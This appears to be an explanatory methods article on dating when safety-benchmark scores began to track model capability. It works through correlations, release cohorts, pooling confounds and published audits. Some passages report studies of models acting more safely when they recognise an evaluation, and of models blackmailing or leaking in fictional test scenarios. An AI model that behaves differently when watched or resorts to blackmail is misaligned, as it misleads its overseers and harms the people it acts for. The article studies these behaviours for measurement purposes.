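# Dating when a safety benchmark began to correlate with model capability

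## What is being dated, and why it matters

Researchers compare AI language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. Capability benchmarks test knowledge and skill in areas such as mathematics or medicine. Safety benchmarks test other behavior that people want from a model, such as refusing to help with a crime or ignoring hostile instructions hidden in a web page. A high score on one kind does not guarantee a high score on the other, since a model can be excellent at mathematics and still be easy to talk into doing harm.

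A safety benchmark's correlation with capability can change, however. Scores may be unrelated to capability among the models available when the benchmark appears, but closely correlated with it among models released two years later. Suppose a developer then reports in a model card (the document that describes a model's properties and test results) that a new model has gained eight points on the benchmark. A reader needs to know whether the gain is evidence about safety or just reflects greater capability, and, if the latter, when scores began to track capability. The date also helps explain why they did. If the correlation rose before developers adopted the benchmark, adoption cannot be the cause.

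Remarks in the literature make it at least plausible that such changes happen. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) mentions in a footnote that the well-known benchmark TruthfulQA seemed less correlated with scale among weaker models than it had since become. No published study seems to have dated such a change with a formal statistical method.

### One number for capability

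A capability score is one number for a model's general ability, which an analyst builds from several capability benchmarks. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used the following recipe to compare safety benchmarks with capability. They drew up a table with a row for each model and a column for each of twelve capability benchmarks. They standardised every column: from each score they subtracted the column's mean, and they divided the result by the column's standard deviation, so that a benchmark with widely scattered scores would not swamp the others. They then computed the first principal component of the table. This is a set of weights, one per benchmark, with squares that add up to 1, and of all such sets it is the one that spreads the models out the most. Finally they projected each model onto it, which means multiplying the model's standardised scores by the weights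 and adding up:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

where z₁ is the model's standardised score on the first benchmark and w₁ that benchmark's weight.

In an invented example with three benchmarks, the first two correlate with each other at 0.8 and with the third at 0.4. The weights are then 0.63, 0.63 and 0.46, so the third benchmark counts for less because it correlates less with the others. A model one standard deviation above the mean on the first two benchmarks and exactly average on the third gets a score of 0.63 + 0.63 + 0 = 1.26. The component accounts for about 70 per cent of the variation in this example. In the real data, Ren and colleagues found 70.8 per cent for chat models and 78.3 per cent for base models, which have had no training after the initial pretraining.

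In reply to a question under the post, adamk suspected that a plain average would give very similar results to the first principal component. With only two benchmarks, the two methods must rank the models identically, because the first principal component weights the benchmarks equally whenever they correlate positively. The choice of method therefore doesn't affect the rankings in *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), an audit of four safety benchmarks for AI agents. It took the mean of two standardised tests, MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA, which asks graduate-level science questions.

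There are also ready-made capability scales. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a statistical model that places results from many benchmarks on a single scale. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index with a release date and a margin of error for each model. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini, released on 12 September 2024, scores 136.64, with a 90 per cent interval from 132.97 to 138.02. Such scales agree well over a wide range of models. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.930 between its own capability measure and Epoch's across 504 models, but adds that almost any competent measure would pass that check. The choice of scale may matter more among models of nearly equal ability. Whichever scale is chosen, an analyst should keep one score for the whole series, because adding models to the table changes the means, standard deviations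 and weights.

### From scores to a correlation

The capability correlation is the correlation across models between capability score and safety benchmark score. It runs from −1 to +1, with safety scores turned so that higher means safer (a rate of successful attacks becomes one minus that rate). Ren and colleagues used Spearman's version, which replaces the scores by ranks. Here are five invented models:

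| Model | Capability score | Safety score | Capability rank | Safety rank | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.6 | 52 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| B | −0.7 | 47 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | 61 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| D | 0.8 | 58 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 1.4 | 70 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

With no ties, Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and S is the sum of the squared rank differences. Here n is 5 and S is 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. If model E had scored 95 instead of 70, the correlation would be the same, because E already ranks first. If E had scored 40, that one change would have lowered the correlation to −0.2.

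A capability-flat benchmark is a safety benchmark whose correlation with capability is near zero on a stated set of models. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models given tools will use dangerous ones, comes close. Its safety score correlated at about 0.10 (Pearson, computed on scores rather than ranks) with the models' ratings on LMArena, where people vote on answers. "Near zero" has no natural boundary. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 0.40 as low, against an average of 0.675 among the capability benchmarks themselves.

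The words "on a stated set of models" matter because the correlation can change as models are added. One of the benchmarks in Wang and colleagues' audit, R-Judge, asks a model to judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Specificity, the share of harmless records that a model correctly passes as harmless, correlated at 0.85 with MMLU on the first nine models and at 0.16 on twenty. A plot of those two values by date would have shown a sharp drop, even though the benchmark had stayed the same and only the list of models had grown.

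To date when the correlation began, the analyst has to choose models by a rule. The analyst groups them into release cohorts, each made up of models first released within a set period, such as a half-year, and compares the correlation in one cohort with that in the next. Pooling all years is riskier because capability rises with release date. *The Price of Intelligence* gives a Spearman correlation of 0.880 between the two across 757 models. Any safety score that also happened to rise over the years would correlate with capability in the pooled data.

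### Three meanings of "began to correlate"

The phrase "began to correlate" can mean that the slope changed, where the slope is the change in safety score per unit of capability score. It can mean that the correlation crossed a preset threshold, perhaps the 0.40 of Ren and colleagues. Or it can mean that the correlation first became detectable in public data, so that anyone testing the published scores would for the first time have rejected the hypothesis of no correlation.

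Slope and correlation are easy to confuse. In the comments on adamk and colleagues' post, the user nostalgebraist pointed out that, once the correlation is known, the slope adds information only about how widely the two sets of scores vary. What comes between them is the residual spread: the variation in safety scores left among models of equal capability. If the relation is a straight line and capability scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each cohort, then

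correlation = slope / √(slope² + residual spread²)

Take an invented benchmark with these values, the residual spread being a standard deviation in points:

| Release cohort | Slope | Residual spread | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 0 | 12 | 0.00 |
| First half of 2024 | 4 | 12 | 0.32 |
| Second half of 2024 | 4 | 10 | 0.37 |
| First half of 2025 | 4 | 8 | 0.45 |
| Second half of 2025 | 4 | 6 | 0.55 |

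Three different dates are correct for this benchmark, depending on what is being dated. The slope changed once, in the first half of 2024. The correlation kept rising for another year and a half because models of equal capability became more alike in safety, and it passed 0.40 in the first half of 2025. If 16 models per cohort have public scores and the observed correlations match the table (real ones would scatter around it), a conventional test at the 5 per cent level first detects the correlation in the second half of 2025. With 16 models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.50 before the test rejects zero.

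These dates answer different questions. A reader looking for a cause will mostly want the date the slope changed, while one deciding how far to trust the benchmark as separate evidence about safety will have more use for the date the correlation crossed the threshold. The detection date depends heavily on how many developers published scores. With 50 models per cohort, the correlation needed for detection drops to about 0.28, and the detection date moves back to the first half of 2024. Samples are usually small. Wang and colleagues, with about 19 models, estimated that the smallest correlation they had an 80 per cent chance of detecting was about 0.62.

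The onset date is the estimated release date from which the capability correlation is higher than before, under a rule stated in advance. The rule has to specify which quantity is tracked, because the slope can change without changing the correlation. For example, if the slope doubles from 4 to 8 and the residual spread doubles from 10 to 20, the correlation stays at 0.37.

### Four clocks

Any benchmark score has at least four dates associated with it: when the benchmark became public, when the model's training data ends, when the model was released, and when somebody ran the test. An onset date, the point at which a benchmark began to correlate with capability, refers to the model's release date.

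Dating models by when they were trained would often be more interesting, since a benchmark can only affect a model that is still in training. But training dates are hard to establish. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives two dates per model, a "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive, and a "training data cutoff" for the broader range of data. For Claude Haiku 4.5 these are February and July 2025. Other developers give one date or none. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) warns that a stated cutoff may cover only pretraining, and that data developers later collect on users' preferences add some newer information. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which estimates cutoffs by testing what models know, reports that many models have several partial cutoffs.

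Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, did something similar with questions on month-by-month financial news. They looked for the month in which a model's accuracy, after falling, settled at its lower level. Their results allow a comparison with the developers' own dates:

| Model | Release | Stated knowledge cutoff | Lag in months | Measured by Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
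| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 October 2025 | February 2025 | about 8 | February 2025 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 16 February 2026 | about 5 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | March 2026 | 5 to 6 | March 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 30 April 2026 | about 4 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 October 2026 | June 2026 | 3 to 4 | June 2026 |

So release comes roughly three to eight months after the stated cutoff, though for the two GPT models the actual gap looks shorter than the official one. OpenAI discloses that it collected some of Astra's training data as late as August 2026, within about a month of release. Cutoffs differ even among models that researchers test side by side. Of the nine models in *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), six have stated cutoffs of 30 April 2026 or earlier and three have cutoffs in June.

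Release date is the preferred measure mainly because it is available. Li and colleagues found no stated knowledge cutoff for five of their ten models, but all ten had a release date to the day. Paleka and colleagues also call release date a strict upper bound on the knowledge cutoff, apart from later changes to a model's standing instructions, and note that most providers don't change a version's weights after release. A benchmark that appeared after a model's release therefore cannot have shaped that version. But a model released three months after a benchmark may or may not have had it in its training data. Analysts also can't convert release dates into training dates by subtracting a fixed number of months, because the gap has been shrinking, as Paleka and colleagues show.

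A 2023 model tested in 2026 belongs in the 2023 cohort, but the test date is also useful because the scoring software may have changed in the meantime, and sometimes the model has too. Li and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra seven weeks after its release and recorded the test dates, since a developer may later update the model without changing its name.

### What a correlation leaves open

A benchmark that correlates with capability can still measure a real safety property. If a test counts dangerous errors in advice on drug doses, more capable models will probably make fewer of them, and patients are safer as a result. But because of the correlation, researchers can't credit the improvement to safety work in particular. Ren and colleagues conclude from such cases that researchers may do better to work on problems that greater capability won't solve.

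A low correlation does not show that a benchmark is sound either, as the same paper says. Scores assigned at random would not correlate with capability. R-Judge has a subtler problem with its headline metric, F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are right. Wang and colleagues calculated that a program answering "unsafe" every time would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models they tested, all of which could tell safe from unsafe to some degree. F1 also correlated with MMLU at 0.76, while specificity, computed from the same answers, correlated at only 0.16. The onset date therefore depends on the metric as well as the benchmark, and changing the headline metric partway through a series could create an apparent onset even if nothing else had changed.

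Another commenter on the post, shash42, raised the strongest objection, which was that a correlation across existing models may reflect the course of AI development more than any property of the benchmark. More capable models tend to be newer, and their developers may have had more safety research to apply. adamk largely agreed, replying that the correlation depends on which models and capability benchmarks are included and does not establish an intrinsic or causal connection. An earlier draft of the paper had put more emphasis on "model classes", meaning models that share a mix of training techniques, and adamk thought the method made most sense within one class. A series that runs over several years will usually include more than one class, so an onset date may reflect a change of class.

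## Why a correlation can appear, and what each cause looks like over time

A straight-line model is enough to show how safety scores can come to track capability:

safety = a + b × capability + residual

Here a is the expected safety score at a capability score of zero, b is the slope, and the residual is whatever capability does not account for. The earlier formula for the correlation fixed the spread of capability at 1. If that spread can vary, and the residual is unrelated to capability, the formula becomes

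correlation = b·σC / √(b²·σC² + σe²)

where σC is the standard deviation of the capability scores and σe is the residual spread. The constant a does not appear in the formula, so a safety method that adds ten points to every model's score leaves the correlation exactly where it was.

Take an invented benchmark with b = 0.2 and both spreads equal to 1. Its correlation is 0.2/√1.04, or 0.20. Changing any one of the three quantities by a factor of five raises the correlation to 0.71:

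| Change | b | σC | σe | Correlation | Spread of safety scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.02 |
| Slope times five | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Capability spread times five | 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Residual spread divided by five | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.28 |

Of the three causes, only a rising slope means that safety scores respond more strongly to capability. A wider capability spread means that the models being compared differ more in capability, and a smaller residual spread means that models of equal capability have become more alike in safety. A plot of correlations by date looks the same in all three cases, so an analyst needs to estimate b, σC and σe separately for each release cohort. The formula can also adjust for differences in capability spread between cohorts. A cohort with a correlation of 0.60 and a capability spread of 1.5 would have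 a correlation of about 0.45 at a spread of 1, if b and σe stayed the same.

### What could make the slope steeper

Developers may train models with a particular benchmark in mind. This raises scores, but it raises the slope of score against capability only if more capable models gain more from the training, perhaps because the developers with the most capable models also spend the most on safety training. In that case, the correlation should stay flat until the benchmark is public, then jump if developers adopt the benchmark together or climb gradually if they adopt it one by one. It should also be weaker on newly written items that test the same behavior. Controlled training experiments can show whether such training has this effect.

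Comparing several safety benchmarks can narrow down what developers were training for. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran eight of them on up to 192 models. Models that did well on HarmBench, which tests whether they refuse harmful requests, also did well on SORRY-Bench, which tests much the same thing (a correlation of 0.89). Both correlated negatively, between −0.67 and −0.77, with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. So if the developers of capable models started training for stricter refusal, the correlation with capability should rise on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench and fall on OR-Bench-Hard at about the same date. If it rises on all three, stricter refusal can't be the whole explanation.

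A capability threshold is another possible cause, though so far only a hypothesis. Some safety items may be too hard for weak models to understand, in which case differences in capability among those models would not affect their scores. There is some evidence that safety items can demand general skill. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like the other bias benchmarks did. But a single comparison can't show whether BBQ was ever unrelated to reasoning among weaker models.

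A threshold would also be hard to recognise from dates alone. Suppose that safety is flat below a capability score of 0 and rises by one point per unit above it, with a residual spread of 1. Capability scores in each cohort follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the cohort's average goes up by one unit each time:

| Average capability of the cohort | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
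| Correlation | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

The correlation takes several cohorts to rise, even though the threshold is perfectly sharp, because the share of models above the threshold differs between cohorts. A plot of safety against capability is more informative than one against date. If a threshold causes the correlation, the curve bends at the same capability in every cohort, and a weak model released late still falls on the flat part. If training aimed at the benchmark causes it, newer models should score higher than older ones of the same capability.

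The third possibility is that models recognize the test. If models behave more safely when they detect an evaluation, and more capable models detect evaluations more often, scores will rise with capability even if behavior outside the test stays the same. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) supports the link between detection and capability, to the extent that size is a proxy for capability. It examined the internal activations of 15 open models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), looking for a signal that separates evaluation from deployment. It reports that this signal grows with model size along a power law. If this is the cause, the correlation should rise smoothly as models grow.

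*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) suggests otherwise. Across 37 open models from seven families, it attributes awareness mainly to instruction tuning and finds no reliable gain from reasoning modes. If so, awareness would have little effect on the slope in a panel of only instruction-tuned chat models, while a mixed panel might show a jump when such models joined it. The two results may be compatible, since one concerns internal signals and the other behavior.

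Fonseca Rivera and colleagues offer a partial check for test recognition. In the standing instructions, they told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either on every item or only on some. They then used a statistic that detects improbable answer patterns, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones. It flagged at least 80 per cent of the runs with selective caution, at a threshold that also flags 10 per cent of ordinary models. If test recognition explains an onset, the share of flagged models might rise along with the correlation. However, the statistic can miss uniform caution, and detecting that requires an earlier measurement of the same model.

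### What could raise the correlation at a constant slope

If developers converge on the same safety training, the residual spread in safety scores shrinks. The correlation should then rise gradually over several cohorts while the slope stays the same, the safety scores move closer together, and the gaps between developers narrow.

In the panels studied so far, safety scores still vary widely among models of similar capability. Wang and colleagues compared developers on two tests after adjusting for capability. The first measures whether models avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and the second measures resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The effect size for the developer, roughly the share of variation in ranks associated with who made the model, was 0.34 on the first and 0.57 on the second. Among the more capable models they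 tested, scores on the blackmail and leaking test ran from 0.01 to 1.00. In *PropensityBench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet both had high ratings from human voters, but the Gemini model had one of the highest scores for dangerous propensities and the Claude model had one of the lower ones.

Part of the residual spread is measurement error, so a longer or better-scored test could also raise the correlation. The effect may be small for tests that are already long. Wang and colleagues report sampling error for three safety tests, and on each the largest error for any model was at most about a fifth of the spread between models. An error of that size lowers a correlation by only about 2 per cent.

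Capability spread grows when a cohort contains a wider mix of models. Developers now often release families of models that run from very small to very large, and one such release can considerably widen the spread of a half-year cohort. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026), for instance, included open models with 0.6 to 685 billion parameters. The correlation should jump when the mix changes, whether because of new releases or because the analyst has added more small models. It should drop back once the analyst keeps only the range of capability that every cohort covers. Conversely, a series that starts with all kinds of models and ends with only the leading ones will tend to lose its correlation as the range narrows.

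### Why the correlation can vanish again

No model can score above 100 per cent. As more models approach that limit, differences in capability affect scores less.

In the statistical model that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted, the probability P of a safe response follows an S-shaped curve as a model's underlying ability rises, and the curve's steepness is proportional to P(1 − P). On a hypothetical test of 100 identical items, the score rises by about 25 points per unit of ability when P is 0.5, but by about 2 points when P is 0.98. Random error falls proportionally less, from 5 points to 1.4. Even if capability completely determined ability, and ability had a standard deviation of 0.5 across models, the correlation between capability and score would fall from about 0.93 when P is around 0.5 to 0.57 when P is around 0.98.

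The curve is just as flat at the bottom. A very hard safety benchmark may therefore show little correlation with capability at first because nearly every model fails it, then correlate for a few years, and then stop correlating because nearly every model passes. Steady improvement alone can produce this sequence, even if developers don't change how they train models.

Wang and colleagues tested 22 models with one role-play jailbreak prompt, and 11 refused every request, so half the models tied at the test's ceiling. When scores were averaged over three different jailbreak prompts, no model was at the ceiling. After adjusting for capability, the correlation with AgentHarm, a safety benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, was 0.50 with the single prompt and 0.72 with the average. A ceiling can also weaken a safety test's correlation with capability, because it reduces the variation in scores.

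Analysts can watch for this by tracking the share of models that score within a set distance of the maximum. They have to fix the distance in advance because the result depends on it. *The Price of Intelligence* judged whether capability benchmarks were saturated by how many leading models came close to the top score, and found one saturated benchmark at a distance of 2 points, three at 5 points and six at 10. Saturated capability benchmarks can also make the leading models look more alike in capability than they are.

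### The shared time trend

Pooling several years of releases can make two scores correlate just because both rise over time. Suppose that capability and safety are unrelated among models released on the same day, each with a standard deviation of 1, but that both averages rise by 1 a year. An analyst who pools all models released since the start will find a correlation of 0.08 after one year, 0.25 after two, 0.43 after three and 0.57 after four. The correlation passes a threshold of 0.40 in the third year, even though the two scores are still unrelated among models released on the same day.

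The real trends are strong enough to matter. As mentioned, *The Price of Intelligence* found a correlation of 0.880 between capability and release date across 757 models. Nakao and Takemoto gave 72 models control of a simulated hospital robot and issued 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. The share of responses that violated medical ethics correlated at −0.612 with release date, so newer models were safer. If safety and capability were unrelated at any given date, their pooled correlation would be the product of the two date correlations:

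0.880 × 0.612 = 0.54

This is only an illustration, because it combines two different panels and treats rank correlations as linear ones. The result also depends on the choice of models. Nakao and Takemoto found a correlation of −0.403 among proprietary models and −0.463 among open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download). Using these values would lower the product to between 0.35 and 0.41. Even so, date alone could produce a correlation that many readers would take seriously.

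The simplest remedy is to compute the correlation within release cohorts. In the invented example above, the trend contributes only 0.02 to the correlation inside a half-year cohort. But splitting models into cohorts reduces the spread of capability as well as the sample size. If capability correlates at 0.880 with date, its spread among models released at the same time is only 0.47 of the pooled spread. If another benchmark had the same pooled correlation of 0.54 because safety really did depend on capability, the correlation within a single date would be about 0.29, and a cohort of 16 models would usually be too small to detect it. A null result within cohorts is therefore weak evidence that the pooled correlation was spurious.

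The other remedy is to adjust both scores for date by subtracting the value that the release date predicts from each score, then correlating the remainders. With the two date correlations above, a pooled correlation of 0.54 would drop to zero and one of 0.70 would drop to 0.43. This keeps all the models in one analysis, but the quality of the adjustment depends on how accurate the assumed trend is. If both scores jumped in the same month and the analyst fitted a straight line, part of the jump would stay in both sets of remainders and make them correlate.

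In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) applied date adjustment to twelve capability benchmarks, using 96 model configurations. The leading factor, a single dimension along which most of the benchmarks vary together, accounted for 74.5 per cent of their shared variation before the adjustment and 59.6 per cent after it. The 95 per cent interval for the drop ran from −5.3 to +32.7 percentage points, which includes zero. When Zhu kept only one configuration per base model, the drop was 24.1 points. How much the time trend contributes is therefore quite uncertain, even with twelve benchmarks.

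Date adjustment can also remove too much. Zhu points out that newer models come with newer data, algorithms and post-training, so the part of a score that varies with date includes real progress. If a new post-training method made models both more capable and safer, adjustment would remove some of the effect the analyst wanted to date.

Still, release date may not fully explain the correlation. Nakao and Takemoto fitted violation rate to both size and release date for 45 open-weight models. At a given release date, models one standard deviation larger in log size had violation rates 10.5 percentage points lower on average. Size is only a rough proxy for capability, but a time trend alone would not produce this difference.

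### Pooling developers

Developers differ in how capable their models are and in how they train them for safety. Putting their models in one analysis can create a correlation that no developer's own models show, or reverse one that they all show. In this invented example, developers P and Q each have four models, tested on benchmarks X and Y:

| Developer | Capability | Score on X | Score on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
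| P | 1 | 42 | 70 |
| P | 2 | 48 | 72 |
| P | 3 | 40 | 75 |
| P | 4 | 45 | 78 |
| Q | 5 | 72 | 40 |
| Q | 6 | 78 | 42 |
| Q | 7 | 70 | 45 |
| Q | 8 | 75 | 48 |

On X, the rank correlation is zero within each developer and 0.76 across all eight models, because Q's models are both more capable and safer than P's. On Y, it is 1 within each developer and −0.52 across all eight. If P had been the only developer in the panel until 2024 and Q had joined in 2025, a pooled series for X would show a correlation clearly beginning in 2025, even though capability and safety were still uncorrelated within each developer.

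Statisticians call such reversals Simpson's paradox. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) reports one in real data from outside safety research. The paper tests whether the similarity between African languages, measured from a language model's internal representations, predicts how well the model transfers a skill from one language to another. On the task of finding names in text, the correlation was −0.18 when all three models were pooled but between 0.37 and 0.60 within each model.

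Pooling model families can also hide a correlation. Nakao and Takemoto compared the rate at which models carried out harmful instructions with the rate at which they refused harmless ones. Across all 72 models the correlation was −0.099. Among the seven Claude models it was −0.893, and among the seven Gemini models −0.821, so within those two families the safer models tended to refuse harmless requests more often.

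To remove differences between developers, an analyst can subtract each developer's average from its models' scores before correlating, or compute a correlation for each developer and average the results. Wang and colleagues used the second method for the six developers with at least four models each. The correlations between capability and safety were positive for some developers and negative for others, and averaged −0.14 on the blackmail and leaking test and 0.26 on the jailbreak test. These figures are rough because each developer has few models, and some developers' models cover a narrow range of capability. Removing differences between developers also removes any real tendency for developers of more capable models to make safer ones.

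Another check is to hold the mix of developers constant. When Wang and colleagues expanded their panel from 21 to 40 models, the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks moved from −0.44 to −0.16. They then drew subsets of the larger panel with the original mix of developers and got a median correlation of −0.17, so the new mix alone doesn't explain the shift. The shift may still be due to chance, since the interval for the change included zero.

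Models from one family also tend to score alike, so ten models from one family provide less information than ten from ten families. Desai and colleagues account for this by resampling whole families, rather than individual models, from their set of 31 when they calculate margins of error. Treating every model as independent would make the margins too narrow, and an analyst could then mistake a run of similar releases from one developer for a change across the field.

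## What repeated snapshots of models show

A snapshot measures a benchmark's correlation with capability once, on one set of models. Two snapshots can narrow down when the correlation began. If a benchmark shows no correlation among models released up to mid-2024 and a clear one among models released in 2026, the correlation began between those dates. As with release cohorts, this range depends on when the models were released, not when they were tested.

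The bracket is wider than the gap between the two snapshots, because each snapshot covers a range of release dates and the correlation could have begun within either range. In a hypothetical case, the first snapshot covers models released from January 2023 to June 2024, and the second covers July 2025 to June 2026. Models come out at a steady rate, and the correlation is 0.71 among those released after it begins. If it began in April 2024, only a sixth of the models in the first snapshot would show it, and the correlation across that snapshot would be about 0.15, which most readers would take for zero. If it began in October 2025, three quarters of the models in the second snapshot would show it, and the correlation across that snapshot would be about 0.57.

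Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. With 26 models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.39 to differ from zero at the 5 per cent level. Showing that two snapshots differ takes a larger gap. If one set of 26 models gave a correlation of exactly zero, a second set of 26 would have to give about 0.53 for a standard test to count the two results as different. A non-significant result followed by a significant one is therefore not enough to show that the correlation changed.

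This assumes that the snapshots differ only in their models' release dates. If the second snapshot also uses a different capability score, test version or kind of model, any of these could produce the change in correlation.

### The 2024 baseline

The natural first snapshot is the 2024 study by Ren and colleagues. They analysed 26 chat models and 27 base models separately, and correlated the twelve-benchmark capability score described earlier with a wide range of safety benchmarks. These are some of the results for chat models:

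| Benchmark | What it tests | Capability correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| ANLI | Judging whether one sentence follows from another, on deliberately tricky items | 0.82 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| BBQ, disambiguated questions | Social bias where the text settles the answer | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions about people | 0.33 |
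| CrowS-Pairs | Preference for stereotyped sentences | 0.29 |
| HarmBench with GCG attacks | Resistance to computer-generated jailbreaks | −0.28 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Social bias where the text leaves the answer open | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Unethical behavior in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

About half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated highly with capability. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may correlate with capability while tests of behavioral tendencies do not, but they warn against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlation. Their "low" category covers all correlations below 0.40, including strongly negative ones. For example, the more capable chat models were clearly more sycophantic, so the sycophancy test was related to capability despite its "low"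 label. CrowS-Pairs and the GCG attacks were closer to uncorrelated with capability, but the uncertainty is large. With 26 models, a correlation of 0.29 has a 95 per cent interval from roughly −0.13 to 0.61.

The study pools models regardless of release date, so it provides a single snapshot and can't show when any of these correlations began. Ren and colleagues write that ANLI and a similar test for image models may have captured distinct properties in earlier models, but now appear largely indistinguishable from overall performance. This is plausible because ANLI was built from items that fooled the best models of its day, but the study gives no correlation for those earlier models. Ren and colleagues also advise developers to reassess safety benchmarks regularly as new training techniques come into use.

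The results also show how much a second snapshot could differ for reasons unrelated to time:

- The two halves of BBQ gave −0.37 and 0.77 on the same models. If one study used the ambiguous questions and a later one the disambiguated questions, their results would look like a dramatic onset.
- MT-Bench correlated with capability at 0.64 among base models and 0.79 among chat models, so a change in the mix of models could also raise the correlation.
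- CrowS-Pairs correlated at 0.29 with the capability score but at 0.03 with the amount of computation used in training, which Ren and colleagues could obtain or estimate for 21 of the 26 chat models. Whether a benchmark counts as flat can therefore depend on the yardstick.

### The same protocol on more models

The July 2026 audit by Wang and colleagues comes closer to a repeated snapshot, because it applied one protocol to successive groups of models. It began with 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 by nine organisations. The audit ran its four benchmarks with their official code and scorers, though not every model produced usable results on each:

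| Benchmark | What it tests | Models with usable results |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | Recognising unsafe actions in records of other agents | 21 |
| InjecAgent | Ignoring hostile instructions hidden in data | 22 |
| AgentHarm | Not carrying out harmful tasks | 19 |
| AgentDojo | Ignoring hostile instructions while working | 5 |

Wang and colleagues ran three further tests for comparison. In one, the model had to complete 40 retail tasks in conversation. The others were the blackmail and leaking test, with 100 decisions per model, and the jailbreak test, which combined each of 50 forbidden requests with three jailbreak prompts.

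The capability scores came from a fixed-protocol rerun, a fresh evaluation of every model on the same 500 MMLU questions and 198 GPQA questions, with the same prompts, software and scorer. These scores replaced the ones that developers had published. In an analysis of five measures, MMLU's loading on the first principal component, which indicates how far it varies along with the other measures, was 0.42 with the developers' scores and 0.74 with the new ones. An analyst who compared a snapshot based on published scores with a later one based on reruns could mistake that improvement in measurement for a change in the models.

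The direction of the correlation depended on the outcome measured. Among the original models, capability correlated at 0.60 with success on the retail tasks, at 0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks and at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks. More capable models tended to blackmail or leak more often, but there were large exceptions. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini, one of the more capable models in the panel, blackmailed or leaked in 1 per cent of its decisions.

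Wang and colleagues then added models in two stages, which their own records place between 7 and 12 July 2026. They tested the new models for capability, for blackmail and leaking, and for resistance to jailbreaks. The correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks came out as follows:

| Group | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Original panel | 21 | −0.45 |
| First addition | 6 | 0.54 |
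| Second addition | 13 | 0.01 |
| Both additions | 19 | 0.07 |
| All models | 40 | −0.16 |

The original figure is −0.45 here instead of −0.44 because Wang and colleagues recalculated the capability scores on the larger set of models.

The apparent disappearance, or even reversal, of the correlation among newer models could be due to chance. The figure of 0.54 is based on six models, and if capability and safety were unrelated, six models would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about three times in ten. Comparing the original 21 models with all 19 additions is more informative. By a standard approximation that treats the models as independent, the difference is about 1.6 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 2. Wang and colleagues estimate the change from the original panel to the full set of 40 at 0.27, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.25 to 0.78. They say that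 a generational change is compatible with the results but not established.

The added models may not be a later generation. The appendix calls them the "2026" expansion but gives no release dates. One of the first six appears to be GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, within the period the original panel covers. The label probably refers to when the audit took place. The additions therefore show how much the correlation depends on the choice of models, but they can't serve as a second release cohort.

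The follow-up also calls for caution because Wang and colleagues planned each stage after seeing earlier results. Before the second stage, they predicted that the pooled correlation would lie between −0.20 and 0.25, with an interval that excluded −0.44. The estimate of −0.16 fell in the predicted range, but its interval, from −0.54 to 0.22, included −0.44. They also note that the pooled set includes the observations that prompted the follow-up, so it is not an independent confirmation. The same problem can arise whenever analysts retest a benchmark because its first correlation was surprisingly low. Part of such a result is usually chance, so the next measurement will tend to be higher even if nothing has changed.

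The jailbreak test is an example of a false onset. Its correlation with capability was 0.08 on the original 21 models and 0.34 on the expanded set of 41. The interval for the change runs from −0.14 to 0.69, so the data are consistent with either no change or a large one. Someone who looked only at significance would conclude that a correlation had appeared, because the interval for the second figure, 0.03 to 0.60, excludes zero.

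### Can the 2024 and 2026 results form a bracket?

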